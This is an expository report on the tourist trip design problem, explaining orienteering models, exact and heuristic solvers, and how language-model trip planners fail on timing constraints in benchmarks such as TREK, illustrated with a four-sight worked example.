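# Checking language models' travel plans with solvers from tourist trip research

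## The tourist trip problem and why a model's plan needs checking

The tourist trip design problem is to choose which sights to visit, and when, so that a trip of limited length is worth as much as possible to the traveller. It belongs to operations research, the branch of applied mathematics that deals with decisions such as routing and scheduling, where researchers have studied problems of this kind since the 1980s. Travellers can now give the same problem to a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to answer requests in ordinary words. Google's Gemini, for instance, writes custom itineraries using the company's map, hotel and flight data (Armstrong, 2026, *How Gemini plans such detailed vacation itineraries for you*). A model that uses outside tools like these and works through a task in several steps is called an agent.

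Suppose a visitor asks for a one-day city trip that leaves the hotel at nine, returns by three, and includes as many good sights as will fit. A person or program has to decide which sights to see, in what order, and when each visit starts. *Intelligent Routing System for a Personalised Electronic Tourist Guide* (2009) lists nearly the same decisions, plus the means of transport, and notes that tourists make them many times in one trip because the day departs from the plan. The decisions also depend on each other. A museum that admits nobody after ten has to come first or not at all, and putting it first may mean the visitor reaches another sight after it closes.

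### From a sport to a sightseeing day

The orienteering problem is to choose and order stops to collect the highest total score within a limit on time or distance. It comes from a form of the sport of orienteering in which each control point carries a score and competitors choose which ones to visit in a fixed time. Tsiligirides (1984), in *Heuristic Methods Applied to Orienteering*, derived a mathematical model from that event, tested two approximate algorithms for it, and noted its similarity to the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest round trip through a set of places). Golden, Levy and Vohra (1987) named the problem in *The orienteering problem*.

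The tourist trip problem differs from most routing problems in letting a plan leave places out. The travelling salesman problem and most delivery problems require the most efficient route that visits every location, as Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) explain in *A survey of the orienteering problem*. Choosing what to leave out also matters outside tourism. In *Optimal Service Commitments in Traveling Salesman Problems with Stochastic Demand*, Schmidt, Golak and colleagues (2026) consider a shuttle whose operator has promised an arrival time. In their small example, collecting all three passengers takes 16 units of time, but the operator has promised 11, so the shuttle can collect at most two.

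Vansteenwegen and Van Oudheusden (2007) brought tourism into orienteering research with *The Mobile Tourist Guide*, where they defined the tourist trip design problem as an extension of the orienteering problem. They wanted a handheld device that would store the tourist's preferences and the value of each attraction and could propose a new plan on the spot. In *Metaheuristics for Tourist Trip Planning*, Vansteenwegen, Souffriau and colleagues (2009) modelled trips as a team orienteering problem with time windows (TOPTW). "Team" means that there are several routes, such as the days of a holiday, and a time window is the period in which a visit may begin. By the time *A survey on algorithmic approaches for solving tourist trip design problems* appeared in 2014, the constraints on a plan could also include entrance fees and the weather.

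### Four sights and six hours

This report uses one small example throughout. The traveller's day runs from 09:00 to 15:00 and starts and ends at the hotel. *Optimal algorithm for the orienteering tour problem* (Ramesh, Yoon and Karwan, 1992) treats this version of the problem, in which the trip starts and ends at the same place. Each of the four sights has a score for how much the traveller values it and a time window, shown in the entry column.

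| Sight | Score | Visit (min) | Entry | Travel to hotel (min) | to A | to B | to C | to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 90 | 09:00–10:00 | 20 | – | 15 | 35 | 25 |
| B | 8 | 60 | 10:00–13:00 | 25 | 15 | – | 20 | 30 |
| C | 9 | 90 | 11:00–12:30 | 30 | 35 | 20 | – | 20 |
| D | 5 | 45 | 09:00–14:00 | 15 | 25 | 30 | 20 | – |

The best plan is to visit A, B and C in that order. The visitor leaves the hotel at 09:00, reaches A at 09:20 and stays until 10:50. They then walk to B, arriving at 11:05 and leaving at 12:05, and enter C at 12:25, five minutes before the last admission. The visit to C ends at 13:55, and the visitor is back at the hotel at 14:25. The plan's total score is 10 + 8 + 9 = 27.

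No plan that fits in the day has a higher total than visiting A, B and C. Seeing all four sights would take at least 375 minutes, with 285 for the visits and 90 for the shortest round trip from the hotel, but the day has only 360. At least one sight has to be dropped, and A, B and C have the highest total of any three.

Suppose a language model receives the request and drafts the day as A, C, B. The draft goes wrong at the last sight, B, although it contains the right three sights and looks reasonable because they are in order of score.

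| | Best plan: A, B, C | Model's draft: A, C, B |
|---|---|---|
| First visit | A, 09:20–10:50 | A, 09:20–10:50 |
| Second visit | B, 11:05–12:05 | C, 11:25–12:55 |
| Third visit | C, 12:25–13:55 | B, arrival 13:15, last entry 13:00 |
| Back at hotel | 14:25 | 14:40, had B let the visitor in |
| Score | 27 | none, since the plan fails |

The draft is invented for this example, but the mistake is common. In their paper on *ROAM*, a trip planner that pairs a language model with an optimiser, Ye and Lin (2026) give three reasons why model-written itineraries are so often unworkable. Models associate places that occur together in text, so famous sights from distant districts end up on the same day. They account for opening hours and travel times only loosely, if at all. And what they learned in training goes out of date when a museum closes or the weather changes. Live data of the kind Gemini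 uses should help with the third problem, but it does much less for the other two, because a model given every opening hour can still order the stops so that the traveller reaches one when it is closed.

Optimisers also schedule visits outside opening hours when those hours aren't part of the problem they are given. Ye and Lin's system first orders each day's visits to keep travel short, with a bonus for highly rated sights, and then repairs any conflicts with opening hours. When they turned off the repair step, the system scheduled roughly 30% of the attractions outside their opening hours.

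### Constraints, preferences and two kinds of program

A hard constraint is a condition that a plan must meet. In the example, the hard constraints are the entry windows, the visit lengths, the travel times and the return by 15:00. A preference is a condition that a plan can meet to a degree, and the scores in the example express preferences. A plan is feasible if it meets every hard constraint, and the best plan is the feasible plan with the highest total score. A plan's optimality gap is the difference between its score and the best plan's score, as a percentage of the best plan's score.

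The line between constraint and preference depends partly on who sets up the problem. *WorldTravel* (2026), a set of 150 test tasks from ByteDance and Humanlaya Data, counts only timing requirements as hard constraints: bookable entry slots, opening periods, minimum visit lengths, and travel time plus a margin for queues and security. It counts picking the right hotel and adding up the ticket prices correctly as soft constraints. *Trip+* (2026), another benchmark, counts as hard any condition that the traveller's request sets for a proper answer. A reader therefore needs the list of hard constraints to know what "feasible" means.

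How failures are scored matters too. *Trip+* reports the share of hard constraints that a plan passes. If the three entry windows and the return time count as four separate conditions, the draft A, C, B passes three of them, or 75%. *WorldTravel* also measures partial success, but its main figure is the share of tasks with no hard violation, and by that measure the draft would fail. The stricter count seems right, because a traveller who followed the draft would be locked out at 13:15.

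A checker is a program that only tests whether a finished plan meets the stated constraints. A solver searches for a plan that meets them, and some solvers can also prove that no such plan exists or that no other plan is better.

A checker is sound if every plan it passes meets the constraints. One that checked opening times but not last admissions would pass A, C, B, so it would be unsound. Soundness alone doesn't make a checker useful, since a checker that rejected every plan would be sound. A solver is complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. A program told to fit in A, B and C might always go next to the highest-scoring sight left. It would try A, C, B, fail at B, and stop, even though A, B, C would have worked. That program is incomplete, so its failure to find a plan doesn't show that visiting all three sights is impossible.

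### Why checking is quick and finding the best plan is not

Checking the example took one pass through the day with a clock. The general procedure is no more complicated. Write $s_k$ for the time at which the visit to the $k$-th stop begins, $v_k$ for its length, $t_{k,k+1}$ for the travel time to the next stop, and $o_k$ and $c_k$ for the first and last moment of entry. Then

$$s_{k+1} = \max\left(o_{k+1},\; s_k + v_k + t_{k,k+1}\right).$$

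The maximum is there because a visitor who arrives early has to wait. For the first stop, the departure from the hotel replaces the end of the previous visit. The plan is feasible if $s_k \le c_k$ at every stop and the trip home after the last visit finishes by the end of the day. Checking a day with twice as many stops takes about twice as much arithmetic.

Ye and Lin use this kind of recursion in *ROAM*, but their printed version omits waiting and checks arrivals only against the closing time. A checker built on those formulas alone would accept a visitor who arrived an hour before opening. It would also accept one who arrived at the minute of closing, because their interval describes when the building is open. The time windows in this report therefore refer to the start of a visit. Both errors are easy to fix, but either would make a checker unsound, and neither is easy to spot by reading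 an itinerary.

Finding the best plan is harder because the number of possible plans grows rapidly with the number of sights. If a plan is any selection of one or more sights in some order, four sights allow 64 plans, ten allow 9,864,100, and twenty allow about 6.6 billion billion. A computer that tested a billion plans a second would need about 210 years to test all the plans for twenty sights. Good solvers avoid this by discarding enormous numbers of plans without checking each one. Shen and colleagues report an exact method that handled orienteering problems with up to 7,397 locations.

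Still, nobody has a method that is guaranteed to be fast on every case, and there is reason to doubt that one exists. "Fast" here means polynomial time: the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) defines NP in a footnote as the class of problems whose solutions a computer can verify in polynomial time. The orienteering problem is NP-hard, a result that Schmidt and colleagues credit to Golden, Levy and Vohra, so a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Schmidt and colleagues also cite a 2007 proof that, in general, no polynomial-time scheme can come as close to the best score as one likes unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem with quickly verifiable solutions can also be solved quickly.

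Almost all computer scientists expect that P and NP differ, but no one has proved it. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, a blog post of 24 November, put the chance that they differ at 96%. Aaronson had lowered the estimate from 97% to 95% when OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture that certain NP problems need exponentially growing time, and raised it a point after both companies proved an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Many older texts are therefore wrong to say that an NP-hard problem takes exponential time. NP-hardness supports the weaker claim that a method both exact and fast on all cases would be very surprising.

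*WorldTravel* takes advantage of this asymmetry and describes its tasks as "hard to solve, easy to verify". That is true of checking whether a plan is feasible, but not of checking whether it is the best one. For example, a plan could visit A from 09:20 to 10:50, C from 11:25 to 12:55 and D from 13:15 to 14:00, and return to the hotel at 14:15. It meets every constraint, so a sound checker passes it, but its score of 24 is three points, or 11%, below the best. A plan that visited only D would also pass, with a score of 5.

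The checker made no error in either case. It examined only one plan, and whether a plan is best depends on all the others. The proof that 27 is the maximum had to rule out every plan with four sights and compare every set of three, and it was short only because the example is tiny. For larger problems, nobody knows a general way to prove that a plan is best with a proof that is always quick to check. A benchmark can be designed to avoid this difficulty. *WorldTravel*'s annotators often block time slots until only one valid itinerary remains, so any feasible plan is also the best one, but real trips are rarely so constrained. The benchmark's "optimality" figure is the share of soft constraints that feasible plans satisfy, and is not measured against the best possible score.

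### Three ways to combine a model with a solver

The main reason to use a language model alongside a solver is that the model can interpret a traveler's request. Classical trip planners produce feasible routes, as Ye and Lin note, but somebody has to enter the scores by hand, and the programs cannot interpret a sentence such as "old buildings, nothing too crowded, and my father tires easily". Researchers have therefore tried to combine models with solvers, and most of the systems follow one of three patterns or a mixture of them.

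One pattern is to let the model write the plan and then send it any errors to fix. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) proposes that the model generate candidate plans and external critics check them. *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (2024) applies this to travel, in a loop that ends when all critics accept the plan or after ten rounds. In the example, the model would be told that the visitor reaches B at 13:15 but entry ends at 13:00, and it would try again. This pattern needs only a checker, because the model does all the searching for a better plan.

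Another approach is to have the model translate the request into variables and constraints, a step called formalisation, and leave the planning to a solver. *LLMs for Human Mobility* (2026), a survey, describes one system that frames the trip as a question of whether all the constraints can be met at once, and another that turns the request into structured data for an optimiser. The solver's guarantees then apply to the problem as the model wrote it. If the model leaves out the last admission at B, even a sound and complete solver may return A, C, B.

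In the remaining pattern, an optimiser adjusts the model's draft. Zhai and Awasthi (2025), in the Google Research post *Optimizing LLM-based trip planning*, leave qualitative goals to the model and use an optimisation algorithm for quantitative constraints such as budgets and opening hours. This is useful because a draft may reflect wishes that nobody has turned into scores, and an optimiser that changes little will preserve most of them. In the example, it would only have to swap B and C.

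## How operations research finds good trips and proves how good they are

An optimiser can only work on a trip stated as variables and constraints, whether it plans the whole day or adjusts a language model's draft. Operations researchers usually state the TOPTW as a mixed-integer programme, a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers and others, such as clock times, can take any value.

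### The trip as a mixed-integer programme

The version below follows *Implementation of an iterated local search heuristic for the team orienteering problem* (Buijs, 2015), with small changes of notation. There are $n$ sights and $m$ days. Places $0$ and $n+1$ are the hotel at the start and end of the day. For each day $d$, the variable $x_{ijd}$ is 1 if the traveller goes directly from place $i$ to place $j$, $y_{id}$ is 1 if they visit sight $i$, and both are 0 otherwise. The variable $s_{id}$ is the time that visit begins. Sight $i$ has score $p_i$. As before, $v$ is the length of a visit, $t$ is a travel time, and $o$ and $c$ are the earliest and latest entry times.

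The objective is to make the total score of the visited sights as large as possible:

$$\max \sum_{d=1}^{m} \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i\, y_{id}$$

Every day has to leave the hotel once and come back once:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n+1} x_{0jd} = \sum_{i=0}^{n} x_{i,n+1,d} = 1$$

A traveller who visits sight $k$ arrives there once and leaves once, and nobody passes through a sight they don't visit. Researchers call this flow conservation. No sight may appear on more than one day:

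$$\sum_{i=0}^{n} x_{ikd} = \sum_{j=1}^{n+1} x_{kjd} = y_{kd}, \qquad \sum_{d=1}^{m} y_{kd} \le 1$$

The last two constraints deal with the clock:

$$s_{id} + v_i + t_{ij} - s_{jd} \le M(1 - x_{ijd}), \qquad o_i \le s_{id} \le c_i$$

Here $M$ is a large number. If the traveller goes from A to C, then $x$ is 1, the right-hand side is zero, and the visit to C must start at least 125 minutes after the visit to A starts (90 for the visit and 35 for the journey). If they don't, the right-hand side is $M$, which is large enough that the inequality holds whatever the times are. The hotel also has a time window, from 09:00 to 15:00 in the example, which ensures that the traveller gets back on time.

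The clock constraint also rules out a loop that doesn't include the hotel. Going from A to B and back to A would require B to start at least 105 minutes after A and A to start at least 75 minutes after B, which is impossible.

A small error in such a programme can change the solver's answer. In the version in Shen and colleagues' survey, the clock constraint includes the travel time but not the length of the visit. Unless each travel time already includes the visit before it, a solver given that programme would schedule all four sights in the example and report a score of 32, which is correct for the programme as written.

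### What real trips add

Most of what travellers ask for beyond scores and opening hours is easy to write down. *A Branch-and-Check Approach for the Tourist Trip Design Problem with Rich Constraints* (Vu, Kergosien and colleagues, 2020) comes from a project for visitors to the region around Tours in France, where a single castle may offer its rooms, garden and restaurant as separate activities. The model plans one day, so its variables need no index for the day.

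| Rule | Example | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Entrance fees $b_i$ come to at most $B$ | $\sum b_i y_i \le B$ |
| Required sight | The trip must include this castle | $y_i = 1$ |
| Category | At least one garden and at most two | $1 \le \sum_{\text{gardens}} y_i \le 2$ |
| Exclusion | Castle alone or castle with garden, but not both entries | $y_i + y_j \le 1$ |
| Implication | Anyone who visits $i$ also visits $j$ | $y_i \le y_j$ |
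| Precedence | Balzac's birthplace before his school | $i$ ends before $j$ begins, if the trip has both |

All of these except precedence depend only on which sights are in the trip, not on when they are visited. This helps in solving the problem.

Required sights are easy to write as constraints, but they can make even finding a feasible plan NP-hard, as Shen and colleagues point out. Without required sights, a feasible plan always exists, because the traveller can stay at the hotel and score nothing.

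Some museums close for lunch, which gives them two time windows a day. *The Multiconstraint Team Orienteering Problem with Multiple Time Windows* (2013) allows for this, along with extra limits such as those on budget and category. Vu and colleagues reused its test problems but merged each sight's windows into one, from the first opening to the last closing, so their results don't cover lunch breaks.

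With public transport, travel time depends on when the traveller sets off. Suppose the only way from B to C were a ten-minute bus ride, with buses at 12:00 and 12:30. A visitor who left B at 12:05 would reach C at 12:40 and miss the last entry, even though the ride is half as long as the journey in the table. The orienteering library kept by Singapore Management University lists this variant as the time-dependent orienteering problem and has separate test problems for it. Shen and colleagues describe an ant colony method from 2017 that solves realistic cases with road congestion within seconds.

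Martin, Panadero and Juan (January 2026), in *An agile optimization algorithm for the tourist trip design problem*, require a trip of several days to include at least one sight of every type on a list. They apply this rule to the whole trip, while other recent studies apply it to each day's route. Their version suits a traveller who wants one beach and one museum in a long weekend, not both every day. Zhao and Alfandari, in *Design of diversified package tours for the digital travel industry*, study an online agency that offers a fixed number of package tours. Their model controls how much the tours differ from each other.

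### Proving that no trip is better

To prove that a plan is best, a solver needs an upper bound, a number that no feasible plan's score can exceed. Once the solver has lowered the bound to the score of a plan it has already found, no other plan can score higher, and the search can stop.

The proof for the example used the shortest round trip through all four sights, which takes 90 minutes. Finding it means comparing twelve possible round trips, but a rougher minimum for the travel time is enough. In any order, the traveller leaves the hotel and each of the four sights once, and the shortest legs out of those five places take 15, 15, 15, 20 and 15 minutes, or 80 in total. Adding 285 minutes of visits gives at least 365, which is over the 360-minute limit, so at most three sights fit and 27 is the best possible score. Vu and colleagues add an inequality of this kind to their programme because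 it takes almost no computation.

Solvers usually get their first bound from a relaxation, an easier version of the problem with some rules dropped. The standard choice is to let the yes-or-no variables take fractions. If the inequality just described is the only rule kept, the best fractional trip contains all of A, B and D and 95% of C, for 31.6 points. Because C is only partly included, branch-and-bound splits the problem into trips without C and trips with all of it. Trips without C score at most 23. The bound for trips with C is still 31.6, so the solver splits that branch again, on D. It continues until every branch either leaves out a sight, and so scores at most 27, or contains all four and doesn't fit.

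Branch-and-cut speeds this up by adding inequalities, called cuts, that remove fractional solutions but no real trips. The method that solved orienteering problems with 7,397 places uses branch-and-cut, but those problems have one route and no opening hours. For problems with several routes and no opening hours, Shen and colleagues say one 2018 branch-and-cut method is practical up to about 100 places.

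Opening hours weaken the relaxation because of the switch $M$. Vu and colleagues set $M$ as low as they safely can, which is 185 minutes for the leg from A to C. If a fractional solution uses half of that leg, the clock constraint only requires C to start 32.5 minutes after A, although the visit to A alone takes 90. The resulting upper bound is far too high. When Vu and colleagues ran the whole programme in CPLEX, a commercial solver, for five hours instead of one, the upper bounds fell by only about 1% on average.

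#### Choosing the sights first and checking the clock afterwards

Branch-and-check, the method Vu and colleagues propose, avoids much of this by separating the choice of sights from the timetable. The solver first solves a master problem to find the best set of sights under every rule that doesn't involve time. It then checks whether any order of those sights meets the time constraints. If none does, it adds a cut that forbids that combination and solves the master problem again.

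In the example, the solver first picks all four sights in the master problem, for 32 points. The timetable problem then has no solution, so the solver adds the cut $y_A + y_B + y_C + y_D \le 3$. It next picks A, B and C, and solving the timetable problem gives the order A, B, C. The solver now requires at least 28 points. No choice of three sights reaches that, so the search ends, which proves that no better trip exists.

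This simple loop performs badly on larger problems. Vu and colleagues tested it on 37 problems, most with 100 sights and the largest with 233. With every type of rule in force, the basic version solved 10 within an hour, CPLEX solved 11, and the full version solved 30. The basic version checked about 60,000 sets of sights across the test problems, while the full version checked only 193. Much of the difference comes from better cuts. For instance, when a set of twelve sights doesn't fit, the full version computes the most that can fit, perhaps six, and forbids every larger selection from those twelve at once.

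The full method did better on problems with more rules, because the rules leave the master problem fewer sets to propose. Without the added rules, it solved 17 of the 37 problems, according to the results table (the text gives 20). This is encouraging for travel requests with many conditions, but Vu and colleagues built each test around a known plan, so the added rules could never make a problem impossible. For the seven fully constrained problems that stayed unsolved, the upper bound and the best plan found still differed by a third on average.

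#### Building whole days

Branch-and-price works with complete days instead of single legs. Each variable stands for one feasible day trip, and the master problem chooses one trip per day so that no sight appears twice. There are too many day trips to list, so the solver starts with a few and repeatedly solves a "pricing" problem to find another that could improve the current mix. When no such trip exists, the solver has solved the relaxation. The resulting bound is usually tighter than one based on single legs, because every trip already meets the time constraints.

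The pricing problem is itself an orienteering problem, and solvers generally use dynamic programming for it. This method extends partial trips one stop at a time and discards those that cannot lead to the best result. If two partial trips have visited the same sights and end at the same place, they have the same score, so the method keeps only the one that finishes earlier. With twenty sights, it keeps at most 10.5 million partial trips, compared with the 6.6 billion billion complete plans counted earlier.

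Even that is impractical with 100 sights, so programmers use decremental state space relaxation, in which the program at first doesn't record which sights a trip has visited. If the best trip it finds goes to the same sight twice, it starts recording visits to that sight and runs again. In *Enhanced exact solution methods for the Team Orienteering Problem*, Keshtkaran, Ziarati and colleagues combined this with a search from both ends of the route and solved 17 benchmark problems that nobody had solved before.

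The newest exact method for the TOPTW comes from satellite scheduling. An agile observation satellite has to choose which targets to photograph and in what order. Each target has a profit and several windows when it is visible, so the problem is close to planning a sightseeing trip. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Branch-and-cut-and-price for agile earth observation satellite scheduling*, also ran their algorithm on the ordinary TOPTW. According to Shen and colleagues, it is more than six times as fast as the best earlier exact methods on the standard test problems.

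The number of sights is only a rough guide to difficulty. According to *Beware of the Classical Benchmark Instances for the Traveling Salesman Problem* (2025), researchers widely believe that the travelling salesman problem with time windows is hardest when the windows are loose. That would fit the example, where A's early closing forces it to the front and rules out most of the possible orders. In a city where every sight is open from nine to six, the opening hours don't rule out orders in this way.

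### Iterated local search, step by step

A tourist who finds a museum closed needs a new plan quickly and will not wait an hour for proof that it is the best one. *Iterated local search for the team orienteering problem with time windows* (Vansteenwegen, Souffriau and colleagues, 2009) presents the best-known fast method, which alternates between adding sights until no more fit and removing a few to make room for others. Buijs reimplemented it and describes each step.

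The method is fast because it can test an insertion without recalculating the rest of the day. For every stop it stores two numbers. The waiting time is how long the traveller stands outside before the window opens, where $a_i$ is the time of arrival:

$$\text{Wait}_i = \max(0,\; o_i - a_i)$$

The maximum shift is how much later the visit could start without making it, or anything after it, too late:

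$$\text{MaxShift}_i = \min\left(c_i - s_i,\; \text{Wait}_{i+1} + \text{MaxShift}_{i+1}\right)$$

The program computes these from the end of the day backwards. Take a trip that so far contains only A and C.

| Stop | Start | Last possible entry | Maximum shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 09:20 | 10:00 | 40 min |
| C | 11:25 | 12:30 | 65 min |
| Hotel | 13:25 | 15:00 | 95 min |

Inserting a sight $j$ between stops $i$ and $k$ delays the arrival at $k$ by

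$$\text{Shift}_j = t_{ij} + \text{Wait}_j + v_j + t_{jk} - t_{ik}.$$

The insertion is feasible if $j$ itself starts within its window and $\text{Shift}_j \le \text{Wait}_k + \text{MaxShift}_k$. Putting B between A and C adds 15 minutes of travel to B, 60 for the visit and 20 of travel to C, and saves the 35 minutes of the direct journey. That delays C by 60 minutes, which is within the 65 allowed, so B fits. The comparison would take just as long if thirty more stops followed C, because C's maximum shift already accounts for all of them. The program goes through the day and updates its records only after it actually inserts a stop. Inserting B reduces C's maximum shift to 5 minutes.

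When several sights would fit, the program finds the cheapest feasible position for each and inserts the sight with the highest ratio

$$\frac{p_j^2}{\text{Shift}_j}.$$

The program squares the score because, with time windows and waiting, the score is a better guide to an insertion's worth than the minutes it adds. In the example, the program starts from an empty day and inserts A and then B. C would now add 115 minutes for 9 points, and D would add 65 minutes for 5 points. Without squaring, their points per minute are almost equal, 0.078 for C and 0.077 for D. If C had added three more minutes, the program would have chosen D, which would have filled the day at 23 points. With squared scores, C's ratio is clearly higher, 0.70 to 0.38, and the program reaches the best plan at once.

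The search can also get stuck. Suppose it has arrived at A, C, D, the 24-point plan from the previous section. Inserting B before C would still delay C by 60 minutes, but C can now be delayed by at most 45, because a longer delay would make the traveller miss the last entry to D at 14:00. No other position works for B either. The plan is a local optimum, meaning that inserting sights cannot improve it even though a better plan exists.

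The shake step deals with this by removing a run of consecutive visits from each day and shifting the later visits earlier to close the gap. The program then starts inserting visits again. If the shake removes D, C's maximum shift goes back to 65, B has a higher ratio than D, and the program arrives at A, B, C. With each shake, the run starts later in the day and grows by one visit, up to a limit. It shrinks back to a single visit whenever the program finds a new best plan. After 150 rounds in a row without an improvement, the program stops and returns the best plan it has found. It has no upper bound, so it can't determine whether that plan is optimal.

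### Benchmarks, gaps and running times

Researchers compare such methods on shared test problems called instances. The main TOPTW set has 304 instances, made by combining each of 76 maps with trip lengths of one, two, three and four days. The maps have 48 to 288 places and come from two older collections for delivery routing, one by Solomon and one by Cordeau and colleagues. The library at Singapore Management University offers the instances for download.

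Gunawan, Lau and colleagues (2017) compared the leading heuristics on this set in *Well-tuned algorithms for the Team Orienteering Problem with Time Windows* and adjusted the running times for each computer's speed. The gaps are averages, measured from the best known score for each instance.

| Method | Average gap | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated local search (2009) | 3.20% | 2.8 s |
| Greedy randomised iterated local search (2013) | 3.87% | 9.7 s |
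| Granular variable neighbourhood search (2012) | 1.74% | 24.8 s |
| Slow simulated annealing (2012) | 1.09% | 81.2 s |
| Three-component heuristic (2014) | 0.69% | 233.7 s |
| Gunawan and colleagues' hybrid, given the same time | 0.61% | 233.7 s |
| Variable neighbourhood search (2010) | 1.42% | 344.3 s |
| Ant colony system (2009, improved 2011) | 2.33% | 792 s |

The comparison is approximate, since some figures come from a single run and others are averages over several. Still, the search clearly achieves most of what it can in the first few seconds. Gunawan and colleagues combine iterated local search with simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse plan, but less and less often as the run goes on. This lets the search escape local optima that the shake step fails to escape.

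The ant colony system builds many trips at random, favouring legs from the best trip so far. *An Ant Colony System for Team Orienteering Problems with Time Windows* (Montemanni and Gambardella, 2009) also arranges the left-out sights into spare days. These don't count towards the score, but stretches of them can be swapped into the real days. The table suggests this step isn't worth the time it takes.

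An average gap can hide large differences between groups of instances. The 2009 local search had a gap of 8.5% on one group of three-day Cordeau instances and no gap on one group of four-day Solomon instances. The lowest average gap that Shen and colleagues report for the TOPTW is 0.30%, for a 2020 method by Amarouche and colleagues. This method puts all the sights in one sequence and then computes the best way to cut that sequence into days.

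Most of these percentages are distances from the best known score, which may not be the best possible one, so they can understate how far a plan is from the best. Gunawan and colleagues improved the best known score on 50 of the 304 instances. On one two-day instance it rose from 832 to 843, so the gap for a plan worth 832 went from zero to 1.3%. A gap measured from an upper bound, like the one-third that Vu and colleagues report for their unsolved problems, can only overstate how far a plan is from the best.

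Vansteenwegen and colleagues avoided this problem for 66 further instances by allowing enough routes to visit every place, so that the best possible score is the sum of all the scores. On these, the 2009 local search had an average gap of 1.30% in about six seconds, and the three-component heuristic had one of 0.15% in about five minutes. These gaps are measured against the true optimum, but the best plan in these instances leaves nothing out, and choosing what to leave out is the characteristic difficulty of planning a tourist's day.

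### Where the scores come from

All of these methods take the scores as given. Vu and colleagues describe estimating the scores as the first step and suggest using surveys, visitors' past travel patterns, or figures such as a sight's annual number of visitors. Zhang, Liang and colleagues learn them from where users and their peers have checked in on social networks. Both approaches record what people did, which depends on advertising and what was nearby as well as taste. A language model might also estimate scores from a conversation.

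The solver needs to know how much better one sight is than another, not just how the traveller ranks them. Suppose the example day ended at 14:00. A, B and C would no longer fit, leaving a choice between a trip to A, B and D, worth 23 points, and a trip to A and C, worth 19. If B were worth only 3 points and D only 2, the order of preference would be the same, but the first trip would be worth 15 points and the second still 19, so the second would be better. Few travellers could say whether a cathedral is worth 1.8 or 3 times as much as a market. The difference between a gap of 1% and one of 0.3% hardly matters compared with errors of that size.

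Adding up the scores also assumes that a third art gallery is worth as much as it would be if it were the first. Category limits correct this only crudely, since with a limit of two, the second gallery counts in full and the third is forbidden. The basic model also fixes the length of each visit, so it can't score a one-hour museum visit lower than a two-hour one. Shen and colleagues describe newer variants in which the reward grows with the time spent or depends on the time of arrival, but someone then has to estimate how the reward varies with time for each sight.

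The sum also doesn't reflect how tight the day is. The best plan in the example, A, B, C, scores 27 but reaches C only five minutes before the last entry, so its maximum shift at A is also five minutes. The plan A, C, D scores 24, but the traveller could start the first visit 40 minutes late and still see everything. Many people would have a better day with A, C, D, although the standard TOPTW ranks A, B, C higher. Stochastic versions of the problem, which treat travel and visit times as random, can account for tightness if they have data on how much those times vary.

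## How well language models plan trips without a solver

Many tests of language models as trip planners build on *TravelPlanner*, which Xie, Zhang and colleagues published in 2024. In each task, an agent has to search six travel databases and return a plan for a trip of several days. The plan succeeds only if it meets every constraint, including the traveller's conditions and rules of common sense. An agent built on GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, succeeded on 0.6% of the tasks.

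According to *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4 Turbo had to convert each free-form plan into structured data before scripts could check it, so that figure may reflect conversion errors as well as planning. Every task also had a solution, so an agent never had to notice that a request was impossible.

Since 2024, systems that use a solver have scored far higher on *TravelPlanner* than models working alone, as a later section describes. Researchers have also built new tests for models working alone, but these differ in their data, tools and scoring, so their percentages can't be combined with the 0.6% to show a trend.

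### 800 requests with known answers

*TREK*, from July 2026, is the most useful of the new tests here because an agent's failures are hard to attribute to flaws in the test. It has 800 requests, of which 533 are solvable and 267 are impossible. The cities and airports are real, but the 212,530 flights, hotels, attractions and hire cars that an agent can book in 375 cities are invented. Because the data never change, a program can score every plan by fixed rules, without a language model as judge.

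Each solvable request comes with a reference plan that scores 1.0, the maximum, under the same program, so a full score is always possible. Ten doctoral researchers and five people from the travel industry rated these plans for realism and for whether a traveller could follow them. The average rating was 4.25 out of 5, and Qi and colleagues revised the plans that got low ratings.

A request gives the cities, the number of days and travellers, and a budget. Most also name up to three types of traveller, such as "with pets" or "elderly travelers". To solve a task completely, an agent must include everything the traveller asked for, book only things that exist, stay within the budget, respect opening hours, leave enough time for every journey, and choose hotels and sights that suit the type of traveller. Half of the solvable requests have a budget only 2–10% above the cost of a cheap reference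 plan.

Qi and colleagues tested 15 agents from ten companies without giving them a solver. Each agent could make up to 15 calls to search tools for flights, hotels, attractions and cars. Another tool, which didn't count toward the limit, returned the exact minimum travel time that the scoring program would require. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 did best, completely solving 46.2% of the solvable tasks. The median agent solved 6.6%, and the weakest solved none.

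The table shows how often four of the agents failed each kind of requirement, as a percentage of the tasks to which it applied.

| | GPT-5.6 | Kimi K2.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Nova Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Solvable tasks solved completely** | 46.2 | 17.1 | 4.9 | 0.0 |
| Unstated needs not met | 53.7 | 73.1 | 77.3 | 89.6 |
| Too little time for a journey | 13.3 | 50.7 | 85.4 | 89.5 |
| Requested item missing | 12.8 | 19.3 | 15.0 | 78.2 |
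| City left out of a multi-city trip | 9.6 | 9.9 | 6.7 | 37.9 |
| Visit too short or outside opening hours | 5.4 | 16.9 | 10.1 | 59.5 |
| Over budget | 5.3 | 8.3 | 8.6 | 27.0 |
| Invented booking | 5.1 | 7.1 | 5.4 | 27.8 |

### Knowing the travel time is not enough

DeepSeek V3.2 solved only 4.9% of the tasks, largely because 85.4% of its plans allowed too little time for at least one journey. It invented bookings about as rarely as GPT-5.6 and left out fewer cities, but a plan has to be right in every respect to solve a task.

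Agents could have looked up all of those times. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next used the free travel-time tool on 95.6% of tasks, more than any other agent, and still failed the travel-time requirement on 93.8%. The tool gives how long a journey takes, but the agent still has to put the stops in an order that works, which the draft A, C, B failed to do in the four-sight example. A solver would help most with this kind of failure, which is common in every agent tested except the best one.

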